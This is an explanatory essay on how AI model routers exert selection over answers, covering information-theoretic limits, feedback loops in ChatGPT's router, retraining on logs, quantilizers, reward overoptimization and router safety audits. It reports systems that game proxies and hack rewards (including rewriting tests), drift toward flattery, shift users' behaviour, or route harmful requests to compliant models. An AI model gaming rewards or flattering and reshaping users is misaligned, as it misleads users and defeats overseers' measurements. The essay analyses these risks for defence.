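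Mutual information is also a poor guarantee against rare events, as Dwork and colleagues warn. They calculate that if a bad event would have a probability of one in a million when a choice is independent of the data, 3 bits of mutual information between the choice and the data could raise that to about 7.5%. Knowing that the choice was among only eight options gives a much stronger guarantee, of at most eight in a million. Mutual information, like KL divergence, is an average, so it can be small even when a few cases are extreme.

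### Steering towards a joint outcome

A single decision is enough in the harmful-answer example because every harmful answer comes from the same model. Other joint outcomes need different models for different queries. Suppose many companies each request software for a login page and an intruder alarm in separate queries. One of eight models leaves a security flaw in 8% of its login pages, and another leaves one in 8% of its alarms. The other six leave neither flaw. A burglar needs both flaws at the same company.

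Random routing produces both flaws at 0.01% of companies, and a router that always uses the same model never produces both. A router that sends login pages to the first model and alarms to the second produces both at 0.64% of companies, which is 64 times the random rate, or 6 bits. Eight models can be assigned to two kinds of query in 64 ways, so 6 bits is the most that the policy limit allows. Serving a thousand companies instead of one multiplies the expected number of burglaries by a thousand, but the router still follows one of the same 64 assignments.

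A router can aim at this result only if it can tell the two kinds of query apart and whatever selects its policy has some information about how the answers combine. A training signal that scored each answer separately would supply that information only by accident. For example, if users happened to prefer the shorter code that both flawed models write, training could lead the router to the dangerous pair even if nothing measured burglaries. If a reward came only when both flaws were present, the router could learn nothing from scores for individual answers.

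Separate routing choices can be coordinated without communication if they follow a common rule. Suppose instead that a flaw appears only when the same model writes both pieces of software, whichever model that is. Random routing produces the flaw at one company in eight. A router that assigns each company to a model by its customer number produces it at every company, with no message passing between the two queries. *Coordination via a relay* (2012) notes that, more generally, separate parts of a network can coordinate their actions in any way without communicating if they share enough random numbers in advance. For a router, a fixed rule based on customer numbers serves the same purpose as those shared random numbers.

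A shared rule is not enough when the right choice for one query depends on something that only another query reveals. *Coordination Capacity* (2009) studies how much communication a network needs to produce a desired pattern of joint behaviour when only some members have the relevant information. Suppose each login page has one of eight equally likely flaws, and each flaw is exploitable only if a particular one of the eight models writes the alarm. A router that sees only the request for an alarm will pick the matching model one time in eight, whatever its policy. To pick the matching model every time, it needs 3 bits of information from the login page.

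Here bits do add up across queries. A router that remembered the flaw at each of 1,000 companies could match all of them, while one without that memory would do so with probability 2^−3,000. The rule linking eight flaws to eight models takes only 24 bits to specify. The rest of the information comes from the queries. A fixed router that reads one query at a time cannot carry that information from one query to the next, but a router that keeps learning from its users' responses can.

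## When the router learns from the effects of its own choices

Suppose a router with eight models sends a question about back pain to a model that usually ends its answers by offering to explain more. The user accepts the offer and gives a thumbs-up. The company logs the query, the chosen model and the rating, and an overnight training run adjusts the router to pick that model slightly more often for similar questions. The next day, users get more of that model's answers, and the next training run uses their ratings.

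The loop has five steps: the router chooses a model, the model answers, the user reacts, the system logs part of the reaction, and training updates the router. A router with a fixed rule goes through only the first two steps, so serving more queries puts no further selection on its policy. A router that keeps updating starts each day with the policy produced by the previous day's updates.

Logging discards most of what happened. The user may have come away misinformed or relieved, but the update uses only the yes-or-no rating the system recorded. That rating gives the router at most 1 bit of information, counted the same way as for training labels.

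Selection builds up only where something retains it. With a router, there are four places where that could happen, and the evidence for them is very uneven:

| What retains the selection | What would change | Evidence for routers |
|---|---|---|
| The router's weights | Which models it picks for which queries | Documented |
| Users' habits | What people ask, how often, and what they come to prefer | Reported in part, mostly inferred |
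| Models retrained on routed logs | What the models in the pool write | Inferred |
| Developers competing for traffic | Which models exist to choose from | Inferred |

### Routers that learn from ratings

Developers often build a router that learns in use as a contextual bandit, a learner that receives some context, picks an action and gets feedback only on that action (*Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback*, 2025). Here the context is the query and the action is the choice of model. The router gets no feedback on how the other seven models would have answered that query, so it sometimes has to try models it rates lower, in case it has underrated them.

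Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MixLLM*, describe a router of this kind. Small predictors estimate the quality and cost of each model's answer. The router adds a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as a model handles more queries like the current one, and subtracts a penalty for models that would keep the user waiting. After deployment, it also learns from users who mark answers as good or not good. A small network gives each model i a score sᵢ for the query, and the training method converts the scores into probabilities:

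π(i) = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₖ))

Each update then changes the network in the direction that raises log π for the chosen model, in proportion to the rating. Suppose all eight models start with equal scores, so each has a probability of 12.5%. If the scores were free to move independently and the step size were 0.5, one good rating would raise the chosen model's probability to 19.1%, a gain of 0.61 bits. A second good rating for that model on the same kind of query would raise it to 27%. More good ratings would raise it further, but the gain for any one kind of query cannot exceed the per-query limit of 3 bits.

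A loop like this can reinforce itself even if users never change. The update treats the chosen model as a random draw from π, but MixLLM picks the model with the highest total score. If a good rating counts as 1 and a bad one as 0, an update can only strengthen the choice the router already made. Suppose users like 60% of one model's answers and would like 90% of another's. A router that starts by choosing the weaker model will collect likes for it and no ratings for the better one. The uncertainty bonus works against this because it stays large for the model that has handled few queries, but whether it is enough depends on the weight the operator gives it.

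*OrcaRouter* (2026) describes a more recent bandit router, which its developers first train on feedback about every model's answers. Operators can then freeze it or let it keep updating on feedback about the chosen model only. The router retains selection from its users only if it keeps updating, so knowing that a company uses a "learned router" isn't enough to tell whether a feedback loop exists.

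Experiments on these routers provide little evidence about the rest of the loop, because they usually replay recorded data. *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing* (2026) notes that an earlier bandit router was tested on static benchmark logs rather than on feedback from continuing use. *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (2026) acknowledges the same limitation in its own work, and *Conversational Generalized Linear Bandits with Hybrid Feedback* (2026) combines logged results with synthetic feedback. In a replay, the router's choices don't affect the next query, so the test can show that a router's weights retain selection but not whether users would change in response.

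### ChatGPT's router

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it added a router to ChatGPT that learned from real users. The router chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. According to the system card released with GPT-5, the router based its choice on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools it needed, and any explicit request to think hard. OpenAI trained the router continuously on signals that included users switching models, preference rates for responses, and measured correctness, so all five steps of the loop were in place.

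Many users immediately disliked GPT-5's router. In *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, Goldman (2025) reported complaints about a lack of control and the loss of favourite older models. OpenAI brought back GPT-4o, the main earlier model, for some paying users and said it had fixed faults in the routing.

The router changed which models people used. Willison (2025) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that the share of users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers.

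On 11 December 2025, OpenAI ended automatic switching for users of the free plan and of Go, its cheapest subscription. Storyboard18's *ChatGPT free users shifted to GPT-5.2 Instant* (2025) reports that the stated purpose was to give users more control over the choice of model. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* relays a different explanation, which a source familiar with the matter gave WIRED. According to that source, the router had reduced the number of people using ChatGPT each day, because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. The Decoder adds that reasoning models cost more to run. OpenAI told WIRED that feedback showed Free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience.

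The 7% figure gives a rough idea of how selective the router was. If 7% of queries went to the reasoning model and the rest to the fast one, the router's choices could carry at most 0.37 bits of query-dependent information per query, which is the entropy of that split. For the 24% of Plus users, the same calculation gives 0.80 bits. But Altman's percentages count users rather than queries. If every free user sent ten messages a day and those 7% each had one go to the reasoning model, it would receive 0.7% of queries, and the ceiling would fall to 0.06 bits. The ceiling could also be higher than 0.37 bits if the people who got reasoning sent far more messages than everyone else.

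The effect looks larger when compared with the menu that the router replaced. A free user became at least seven times as likely to use a reasoning model on a given day, which is 2.8 bits or more. That exceeds the 1-bit limit for two models because the limit assumes a baseline with an even chance of using either model, while the baseline here is use under the old menu.

In autumn 2025, OpenAI also used the router to send conversations that showed signs of acute distress to reasoning models, according to its *Model Release Notes*. In October, it began sending them to an updated fast model instead, which it said now handled them equally well. These conversations may have been too rare to affect the 0.37 bits noticeably, but the choice of model probably mattered more in them than in most others.

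The most consequential selection in this episode was OpenAI's choice between keeping the router for free users and withdrawing it, which affected hundreds of millions of people. If WIRED's source is right, OpenAI based that decision on daily use of the whole product, which is not among the training signals it named in the system card. Training may instead have made the router better at predicting which answers users would prefer.

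OpenAI kept moving towards faster answers and manual choice. In January 2026, it shortened the standard thinking time of its reasoning model because it had seen that users preferred faster responses. Automatic switching was still available in June, when OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* described an Instant setting that could pass complex requests to the reasoning model. In August, OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced that a single model would now give Plus and Pro subscribers both instant answers and deeper reasoning, with a slider to choose how much it thought. OpenAI retired automatic switching for those subscribers on 14 September, except for safety purposes, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*.

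By late November 2026, most ChatGPT users chose the amount of reasoning themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* says that paying users pick a thinking level, while Free and Go users can press a Think button to make their usual model reason for longer. Business customers still have a setting that adds reasoning automatically. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits* says that workspaces for large organisations and universities do not switch automatically unless they use special routing for medical questions. So the best-known example of a router learning from its users lasted about four months on the free plan and just over a year on the main paid plans.

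### Credit for what users do later

Whether a feedback loop trains a router to change its users depends on what the training rewards. MixLLM's update scores each choice only by the rating of the answer it produced. A router can also learn from what the user does afterwards, such as returning the next day or buying a subscription.

Suppose a router chooses between two models for cooking questions. Users like 80% of the first model's answers and ask ten more questions over the following month. They like only 70% of the second model's answers but ask fifteen more questions, because its answers tend to leave something out. A router trained on the rating of each answer will prefer the first model. If the router is instead rewarded for the total number of liked answers in the month, and each user stays with one model, the first model scores 0.8 × 11 = 8.8 and the second scores 0.7 × 16 = 11.2,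 so the router will prefer the second model even though users like a smaller share of its answers.

Both routers choose between the same two models, so neither can exert more than 1 bit of selection per choice, but they select for different things. The router whose reward includes later behaviour also changes how many queries arrive, and bits per query don't measure that effect.

Developers can create this incentive without intending to. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), Krueger and colleagues consider a content recommendation system that developers judge by how well it predicts clicks. The system can improve its score as intended, by predicting more accurately, or by making its users more predictable. When a system causes a change in its own inputs, the paper calls that change auto-induced distributional shift. An incentive to cause such a shift is hidden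 if the learner behaves as though the incentive were absent, and changing the training method can reveal it.

Krueger and colleagues tested for this with a game modelled on the prisoner's dilemma. At each step, a learner either defects or cooperates. Cooperating lowers its reward now but raises the reward available at the next step by more. The researchers set the learners to value only immediate reward, so a learner that worked as intended would always defect. They then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a learner side by side and periodically replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. Some populations learned to cooperate. Copies that happened to cooperate raised their later rewards and so scored higher, which led population-based training to keep them.

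In a simulated recommendation service, population-based training also led to larger changes in the users. The researchers reduced the problem by moving learners between environments at every step, so that no learner faced the situation it had created.

The equivalent for routers would be the common practice of testing two versions on separate groups of users. Suppose one version's users approve of 82% of its answers throughout an eight-week test. The other version's users approve of 80% at first, but they gradually get used to the style of the model it chooses most often, and by the last week they approve of 85%. A company that compares the last week's ratings will keep the version that changed its users, even though each version learned only from immediate ratings. One such test adds at most 1 bit of selection.

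This requires users who change in response to routing, groups that stay with the same version long enough for the change to affect the results, and a decision based on those results. Reassigning users to a random version every day would remove most of the advantage, much as moving the learners did. It would also make real long-term benefits, such as users learning to ask better questions, harder to detect. Nobody has documented a router that gained from changing its users in this way, so for routers the mechanism remains an inference from simulations.

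### Whether users retain what the router selected

ChatGPT is only weak evidence that users' habits changed. A router that sends people to reasoning models directly raises the number who use them, even if their habits stay the same. A better test would be whether free users who had grown used to reasoning selected it by hand after December 2025. If WIRED's source is right, the fall in daily use was a change in behaviour, but it may have lasted only as long as the slow answers did.

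Social media provides stronger evidence on a related question, though it applies to routers only by analogy. *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (Piccardi et al., 2025) reports a field experiment with 1,256 users of X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. With the participants' consent, a browser extension reordered their feeds for ten days. It moved posts that expressed hostility to political opponents or antidemocratic attitudes up for some people and down for others. Like a router, the extension did not write any of the text that people saw.

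The reordering shifted people's feelings towards the opposing party by a little over 2 points on a 100-point scale, warmer for people who saw fewer hostile posts and colder for people who saw more. The effect on any one person is small, but it came from ten days of changing only the order of posts, and a platform could do the same for everyone.

Feed ranking allows far more selection than choosing a model does. Thirty posts can appear in about 2^108 orders, so ranking them can involve up to 108 bits of selection, compared with 3 bits for a choice among eight models. The posts also came from many people with strong opinions, whereas eight language models may give much the same answer to a political question. The experiment shows that choosing among existing texts can change attitudes, but not how much a router could change them. Ten days of exposure also can't establish that a change lasts,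 which it would have to do for selection to build up in users.

### Models trained on routed logs

A company might use its router's logs to train its next model. The logs would contain more answers from the models that the router favoured, and the new model would learn to write like them. The effects of routing could then persist after the company replaced the router.

How far this can go depends on where new differences between the models come from. Suppose the company trains one successor on the logged answers of all eight models, then replaces all eight with copies of it. An answer can be up to eight times as common in those logs as under random routing, and the successor inherits that increase. But the next router has eight identical models to choose from, so there are no differences to select on and it adds 0 bits.

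Selection can continue if the company also filters the logs by users' ratings, because even a single model writes varied answers. Suppose 0.1% of a model's answers flatter the user. Users approve of all of these and half of the others, and the company trains each new model only on approved answers. If each model reproduces its training data faithfully, the odds of a flattering answer double with every generation:

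| Generations of retraining | Share of flattering answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 3.1% |
| 10 | 51% |
| 20 | 99.9% |

Each generation adds at most 1 bit, but ten generations make flattery about 500 times as common, a total of 9 bits. A company could cause this increase without a router, but a router contributes by deciding which models' answers users get to rate.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach et al., 2024) proves a general result of this kind. In its model, people pick their favourite from several outputs in each round, and a generator trains on the picks. Under the paper's assumptions, the average reward (the score that represents people's preferences) rises towards its maximum, and the variation in reward disappears. When people choose among K outputs, each round can make an output at most K times as likely, just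 as picking one of N finished answers can make an answer at most N times as likely. These increases multiply across rounds because the generator retains the result of each round.

They also find that mixing in original data at every round keeps the generator closer to where it started. In the flattery example, if half the training data always came from the original model, the share of flattering answers would settle at about 2.3% instead of approaching 100%. Companies that train mainly on their own filtered logs are therefore the most exposed to this loop.

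Reusing text can also change it when nobody selects anything. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, studies simple models that predict the next word from a fixed number of preceding words and then learn from their own published text. If a word makes up a share p of the text and a new batch contains M words, the chance that the batch lacks the word altogether is:

(1 − p)^M

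Rare words disappear first, purely by chance. The same formula applies to routed logs, with answers in place of words. Suppose a router sends 1% of queries to a specialist model, which uses an unusual but valuable method in 1% of its answers. In 10,000 logged answers, the method appears once on average, and there is a 37% chance that it does not appear at all. A model trained on logs that lack the method could not learn it from them, even though no user ever rated it badly.

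Riis proves that the outcome of repeated selection depends on the standard for publication. If models publish whatever they generate, the text settles into a state that a model with a short memory could reproduce, and looking further ahead no longer helps. If publication rewards quality or correctness in a way that a short-memory model cannot satisfy, richer structure survives. A company that retrains its models on its logs might therefore improve them by keeping only answers with verified results. If it kept whatever users liked, the models' answers could become less varied and more flattering.

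Applying these results to routers is again an analogy. Ferbach and colleagues analyse generators trained on curated samples, and Riis uses models far simpler than those in a real pool. Real developers also add new human writing and test their models between generations, and can remove an unwanted behaviour once they notice it.

### Developers competing for traffic

Routers can also affect which models get built. If a popular router sends millions of queries to the models that score best by its criteria, developers have a commercial reason to build models that score well. This is an inference from incentives, and there are no documented cases of a developer changing a model to win a router's traffic. OpenAI came fairly close when it shortened a model's thinking times to suit users' preferences, but it owned both the router and the models.

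The effect would depend on what the router rewards. Rewarding low prices encourages developers to make their models cheaper, and rewarding verified correctness encourages better answers. If the router rewards user ratings, developers gain from anything that raises them, including flattery and ending every answer with another question.

Competition between developers would remove the limit that a fixed pool imposes. A router can choose only among the k models it has, but each developer can try thousands of variants before offering one, so the next generation could behave in ways no current model does. Developers would do most of that selection themselves, using the router's standard to judge success.

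The usual measurement could also miss such a change. In the earlier example of one chatty model among eight, a router that always picked that model raised the share of answers ending with a question from 14% to 80%, a gain of 2.5 bits. Suppose the other seven developers see that model getting the traffic and copy its habit. Random routing would then also produce the habit in 80% of answers, so the router's measured selection would fall to 0 bits, even though all eight models would now have the habit. Comparing the router with random routing over the original eight models would still give 2.5 bits, but an auditor could make that comparison only if someone had kept those models or a record of their answers.

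## How much harm a few bits of selection can do

Anyone who knows how much harm the baseline does can turn a limit on selection into a limit on harm. A decade ago, an AI safety researcher used the same reasoning to design agents that avoid pursuing a goal too hard.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed quantilizers in a 2016 workshop paper. MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an AI system tasked with winning money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash. An agent that searches for the single best plan may well find one with such a side effect. A quantilizer instead starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by their likelihood. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q.

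Restricting the choice to the top tenth makes each action in that tenth ten times as likely and rules out the rest. Let γ(a) be the trusted probability of action a, Q(a) the quantilizer's probability, and c(a) a cost of zero or more that the designers forgot to include in the goal. Since Q(a) is never more than γ(a)/q, the expected costs satisfy:

sum of Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × sum of γ(a) × c(a)

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 therefore does at most 10 times the expected harm of the trusted distribution, and one with q = 0.01 at most 100 times. These bounds hold even if the designers don't know what the harm is. Taylor also showed that no other strategy with the same guarantee achieves more of the stated goal.

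A router that always picks the top-ranked of eight models is a quantilizer with q = 1/8 and random routing as its trusted distribution, so its expected harm on a single query is at most eight times that of random routing. The same bound holds for any other router over those models, including one trained to do damage.

But Taylor's bound is useful only when people have a reason to trust the baseline. A router's baseline is random routing, which nobody adopts for its safety. MIRI also warns that quantilizers depend strongly on the starting distribution and behave poorly in repeated games, and routers have both problems.

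### The same three bits with two pools

If routing randomly among eight models causes a catastrophe once in a billion queries, no router over those models can cause more than eight per billion. Over a million queries, the expected number is at most 0.008, so the chance of even one catastrophe is under 1%. This holds even if an attacker controls the router, as long as the attacker can only choose among the eight models.

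Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below one in a billion takes about three billion tests without a failure, so in practice the one-in-a-billion figure would have to rest partly on an argument about how the models work. A large service could also answer a billion queries, and the same guarantee would then allow eight catastrophes.

The guarantee weakens much faster when the router chooses repeatedly. If the router picks one of eight models at each of ten steps, and random routing at every step leads to catastrophe in one task in a billion, the guarantee is only that the router's catastrophe rate is at most 8^10, or about 1.07 billion, times that rate, which doesn't rule out a catastrophe in every task.

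Suppose one model in a pool of eight gives a dangerous answer to 1% of questions about medicine doses, and the other seven do so once in a billion such questions. Out of a million queries, 10,000 are about doses. Random routing would give about 12.5 dangerous answers. A router that sends every dose question to the first model would give 100, which is within the factor of eight. Sending them all to any one of the other seven would give 0.00001.

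Three bits are enough to send every dose question to a careless model. This could happen without anyone intending it, for example because that model is the cheapest or because users like its confident tone. The router needs to recognise only one topic, and since that topic is 1% of traffic, the total number of questions sent to each model would barely change.

A router can fail more often than any of the models it chooses from, so checking each model's average failure rate is not a complete safeguard. Suppose eight models each fail on a different 1% of queries. They all pass a test that allows a 1% failure rate, and a router that always uses the same model also fails 1% of the time. But a router that reads the query could pick the failing model whenever there is one, and so fail on 8% of queries. In general, a router's failure rate is at most the sum of the models' rates, or at most the worst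 model's rate if the router ignores the query.

The guarantee depends on how often the models in the pool fail, so the factor of eight doesn't protect against common failures. If one model is always wrong and the other seven are always right, random routing scores 87.5%, but a router can use three bits to pick the wrong model every time and reduce the score to zero.

### Selecting too hard for a proxy

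Over-optimization is a likelier problem than a router trained to give dangerous doses, since developers don't train routers to do that. In over-optimization, a proxy tracks quality well enough under mild selection but diverges from it under strong selection.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this using a large "gold" reward model, a network that scores answers, in place of human judgement. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and other reward models, mostly much smaller, learned from those labels. When the researchers selected answers by a learned model's score, the gold score rose at first and later fell.

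For best-of-n sampling, they found that the gold score follows a simple curve. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the improvement is:

d × (α − β × d)

The parameters α and β are fitted to the data. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Selection is most useful early on, since a quarter of the KL divergence at the peak gives three quarters of the maximum gain.

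"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" tested up to 1,000 answers per query, about 6 nats or 8.5 bits, and then confirmed the curve with 60,000 answers, about 10 nats or 14.4 bits. The peak's position in that range varies. Larger reward models, which had a smaller β, and more training data both reduced over-optimization, so how much selection is safe depends on how good the proxy is.

Choosing one of eight models applies at most 2.1 nats of selection, and taking the best of eight answers averages 1.2 nats by the best-of-n formula. Both are near the bottom of the tested range, where quality was usually still rising. This is some evidence that a router making one choice per query will not over-optimize a reasonable proxy, but the comparison is rough. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare different methods of optimization. In their experiments, reinforcement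 learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar effect, and they note that a small, well-aimed change could alter behaviour substantially at low divergence. A router that picks a model for one sensitive topic makes that kind of change. Their gold score is also an average, so a fault in one answer in 10,000 would barely change it.

Random errors in the proxy are less worrying than systematic ones. Suppose the true quality of eight models is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the proxy adds independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest-scoring model is then on average 3.2 points above the mean on the proxy. Quality accounts for a fifth of the proxy's variance, so the model's true quality is on average only a fifth as far above the mean, a gain of 0.64 points. With a perfect proxy, the gain would be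 1.42 points. The errors remove more than half of the possible gain, but the router still does better on average than random choice.

Even one bit of selection can make a router worse than random choice if its errors are systematic. If users prefer the more flattering of two models, and that model is less accurate, a router trained on their votes will pick the less accurate model every time. Quality can fall without rising first because the proxy ranks the only two options in the wrong order.

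More recent studies of best-of-n also find that the quality of the proxy matters as much as the amount of selection. Aminian and colleagues report that over-optimization gets worse as the number of answers grows. They also use a standard inequality, under which the average true score can move by at most √(KL/2) of its full range, with the KL divergence measured in nats. For the best of eight answers, that limit is √0.6, or 77% of the range. A very large loss of quality is therefore possible even at a low divergence if the proxy is bad enough.

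The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted, to three interacting causes. The score leaves out much of what people want, strong optimization finds the gaps, and the model and its evaluator adapt to each other in ways that preserve shared blind spots. The survey's examples range from padding answers with extra words to rewriting the tests meant to check the work. A router that makes one choice is fully exposed to the first problem, because the score it uses may leave out just as much. It is much less exposed to the second, since it can favour a padded answer only if some model in the pool already writes one. The third arises only if the router or the evaluator keeps learning.

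### Heavy-tailed errors

Even a strict limit on KL divergence may not help if the proxy occasionally makes enormous errors. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if a proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high proxy score with almost no divergence from the original model and no real improvement.

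The proof works by making very rare errors much more common. Suppose an automatic judge overrates one answer in a billion by at least 1,000 points. If a policy produces such answers once in a thousand, these answers alone add at least 1 point to the average score. They are a million times as likely as before, but still so rare that the KL divergence is only about 0.02 bits. If errors of a million points occur once in 10^18 answers, producing them once in a million answers gives the same gain with a KL divergence of about 0.00004 bits.

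A router over eight models can't do this, because it can make any answer at most eight times as likely as random routing does. It could raise the rate of the 1,000-point errors from one in a billion to eight in a billion, which adds almost nothing to the average. However heavy the tail, the average amount by which the proxy overrates answers can be at most eight times what it is under random routing. The proof requires a probability ratio that grows without limit, which is impossible with a fixed pool and one choice per query.

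The protection is weaker in systems that choose more than once. Seven choices among eight models allow a factor of about two million, enough for the first example. Retrying until an answer scores above a threshold sets no fixed limit on the ratio. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are independent of true quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually returns average true quality to what it was without selection, because the highest scores then come almost entirely from errors.

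Real proxies may or may not have heavy-tailed errors. The researchers examined two open reward models, whose scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for text that would score very highly. Using the highest-scoring text they found in 1% of answers would have required about 13 nats of divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03. They caution that errors in practice are probably not independent of quality, and that future reward signals could have heavier tails.

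Heavy tails can also mislead a router's training even when the limit holds. A company might train its router on how much users spend. If one customer happens to sign a $50,000 contract after an answer from a weak model, that customer outweighs 4,000 customers who each spend $12. The router may then send everyone to the weak model. No answer becomes more than eight times as likely, but the router uses all 3 bits of selection to choose the wrong model.

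### Where routers send harmful requests

The clearest measurement of a router making safety worse comes from Kassem and colleagues. They took 50 requests for harmful help, presented them plainly and in two disguised forms, and recorded how often each router chose the stronger of its two models:

| Router | Harmful requests sent to the stronger model |
|---|---|
| Matrix factorization, trained on preferences | 4% |
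| BERT classifier, trained on preferences | 8% |
| Language model classifier, trained on preferences | 48% |
| Random choice | 50% |
| Amazon Bedrock, Meta models | 69.3% |
| Amazon Bedrock, Anthropic models | 10% |

The matrix factorization router chose between GPT-4o, the stronger model, and Mistral-7B, the weaker one. Mistral-7B complied with every harmful request in all three forms. GPT-4o complied with none in two of the forms and with 60% in the third. If the 4% share sent to GPT-4o applies to plain requests, the router gets harmful answers to 96% of them, compared with 50% for random choice. This is 0.94 bits of selection, out of a maximum of 1 bit for two models. Sending every plain request to GPT-4o would have produced no harmful answers.

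This could happen even if the router was not selecting for harmful answers. It sent coding and maths questions to the strong model even when they were trivial, and Kassem and colleagues conclude that it relied on the category of the request. Harmful requests apparently fell into a category that the router treated as easy. These models are old, and the shares alone don't measure harm. For example, the 10% for the Anthropic models would matter little if the cheaper model also refused.

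A router trained for safety can produce far fewer harmful answers than random routing. Bhatti and Vaddina used 393 harmful requests and the recorded answers of 44 models. Random routing gave a harmful answer 33.6% of the time, and a router trained to avoid them did so 8.4% of the time. Safe answers rose from 66.4% to 91.6%, so a gain of only 0.46 bits removed three quarters of the harmful answers. The best single model, chosen with hindsight, gave a harmful answer 3.3% of the time.

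That model also refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model, a drawback that harm rates don't measure. For unfamiliar categories, the router's harm rate was 8.2%, compared with 11.3% for the single model a developer would have picked from the training data. As usual with unfamiliar requests, the router had settled on a single model, though not always the one the developer would have picked.

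An agent may read a web page or file containing malicious instructions after the router has chosen a model, and a router that receives only the user's request cannot take them into account. On one benchmark of such attacks, Bhatti and Vaddina calculate that even a perfect router choosing in advance would reduce harm by at most two percentage points, largely because the attacks almost never succeeded against the safest model in the pool. Adding a defence to a vulnerable model made a far larger difference, and the strongest defence cut harm with GPT-4o from 47.7% to 6.8%.

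### Audits and statistical guarantees

A router that passes an operator's tests before deployment may still fail in use. Hu, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Cheapest Feasible Router Fails*, set limits on the average error of a router's answers and on the share of queries it may decline. They tested candidate routers on one sample of recorded queries, deployed the cheapest that passed, and checked it on fresh queries. Across 19 kinds of task, at least one router passed in 92% of cases, but 32% of the deployed routers then broke the limits. In a separate test of learned routers, 334 of 983 did so.

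The cheapest router that passes the test does so partly by luck, because it tends to be close to the limit. A router whose true error rate is exactly at the limit passes about half the time. Selecting the router on one sample and checking it on a second lowered the failure rate only to 21% and led to fewer deployments.

Hu and colleagues got much better results by requiring a safety margin. Their main method allows for sampling error, requires a further margin of five percentage points, and then looks for a well-supported router that costs at most 25% more than the cheapest one left. Failures fell to 0.73% of deployments on the 19 tasks and 3.74% for learned routers. On the 19 tasks, the routers it approved cost more than twice as much per query on average. A ten-point margin alone was nearly as reliable on those tasks, with 1.78% of deployments failing.

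These failures were mostly modest. They exceeded the limits by about 3 points on average, and more than half involved only declining too many queries. The limits were also loose, allowing average errors of 30% to 70%. The study shows how easily selection can defeat an ordinary audit, but it provides no evidence about one-in-a-billion events.

Several other methods offer a formal guarantee. *RACER* (2026) adds one to existing routers to control the risk of choosing a wrong model. *Conformal Arbitrage* lets an operator set a limit on undesirable events, such as factual errors or safety violations, when routing between two models. Hu and colleagues also cite work by Uddin and Bauer (2026) on routing with safety guarantees that make no assumption about how the data are distributed.

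*Conformal Arbitrage* relies on conformal risk control, which sets a threshold using labelled examples. In the simplest case, with f failures among n examples, the threshold is acceptable for a permitted failure rate r if:

(f + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ r

With 999 examples and a permitted rate of 1%, the threshold can allow up to nine failures. A permitted rate of one in a million requires at least 999,999 examples with no failures. These methods are therefore practical for fairly common errors but of little use for catastrophes.

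They also assume that future queries resemble the examples, in the sense that shuffling old and new together would make no difference. An attacker who picks the queries breaks that assumption, and so does a new product that brings in different users. The guarantee is also an average, so a router with a 1% failure rate overall could fail on every question about one illness. The factor of k has neither weakness, but it limits harm only relative to the pool, so an operator who wants an absolute figure has to measure the models.

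### What to inspect in a router

For a task with T choices among k models, the limits combine into one formula. If h is the probability of some harm when every choice is random, then with any router the probability is at most:

k^T × h

An operator can use this to decide how much freedom a router should have. If h is one in a billion and the operator will accept one in a million, k^T can be at most 1,000. With eight models, the router can make three choices, for a factor of 512, but a fourth would exceed the limit. T should be the largest number of choices the software permits, because the task that goes wrong may involve far more choices than a typical one. Settings such as answer length can also count towards k, and a router that writes its own instructions has so many options that the operator has to evaluate it as a language model instead.

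The training signal indicates how much of this limit the router is likely to use, and in which direction. A direct check is to compare the signal for answers with and without a particular fault. If users rate dangerous doses as highly as correct ones, training will not steer the router away from the careless model, and a small price advantage could be enough for the router to choose it. If users rate the dangerous doses more highly, training will favour that model.

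T also depends on the period over which the signal counts rewards. When each answer gets its own rating, training puts little pressure on the router to coordinate its choices. But if the reward depends on what a user does over a month, all the choices made for that user become parts of one task, and a hundred messages routed among eight models allow 300 bits of selection.

Finally, the operator should check the worst model in the pool separately for each sensitive kind of query. An overall average would have hidden the model that gives dangerous doses, because only 1% of queries were about doses. Removing that model lowers the maximum number of dangerous answers any router could cause from 100 per 10,000 queries to 0.00007. The operator should also test each model on the queries the router actually sends it, which may be harder or riskier than average.
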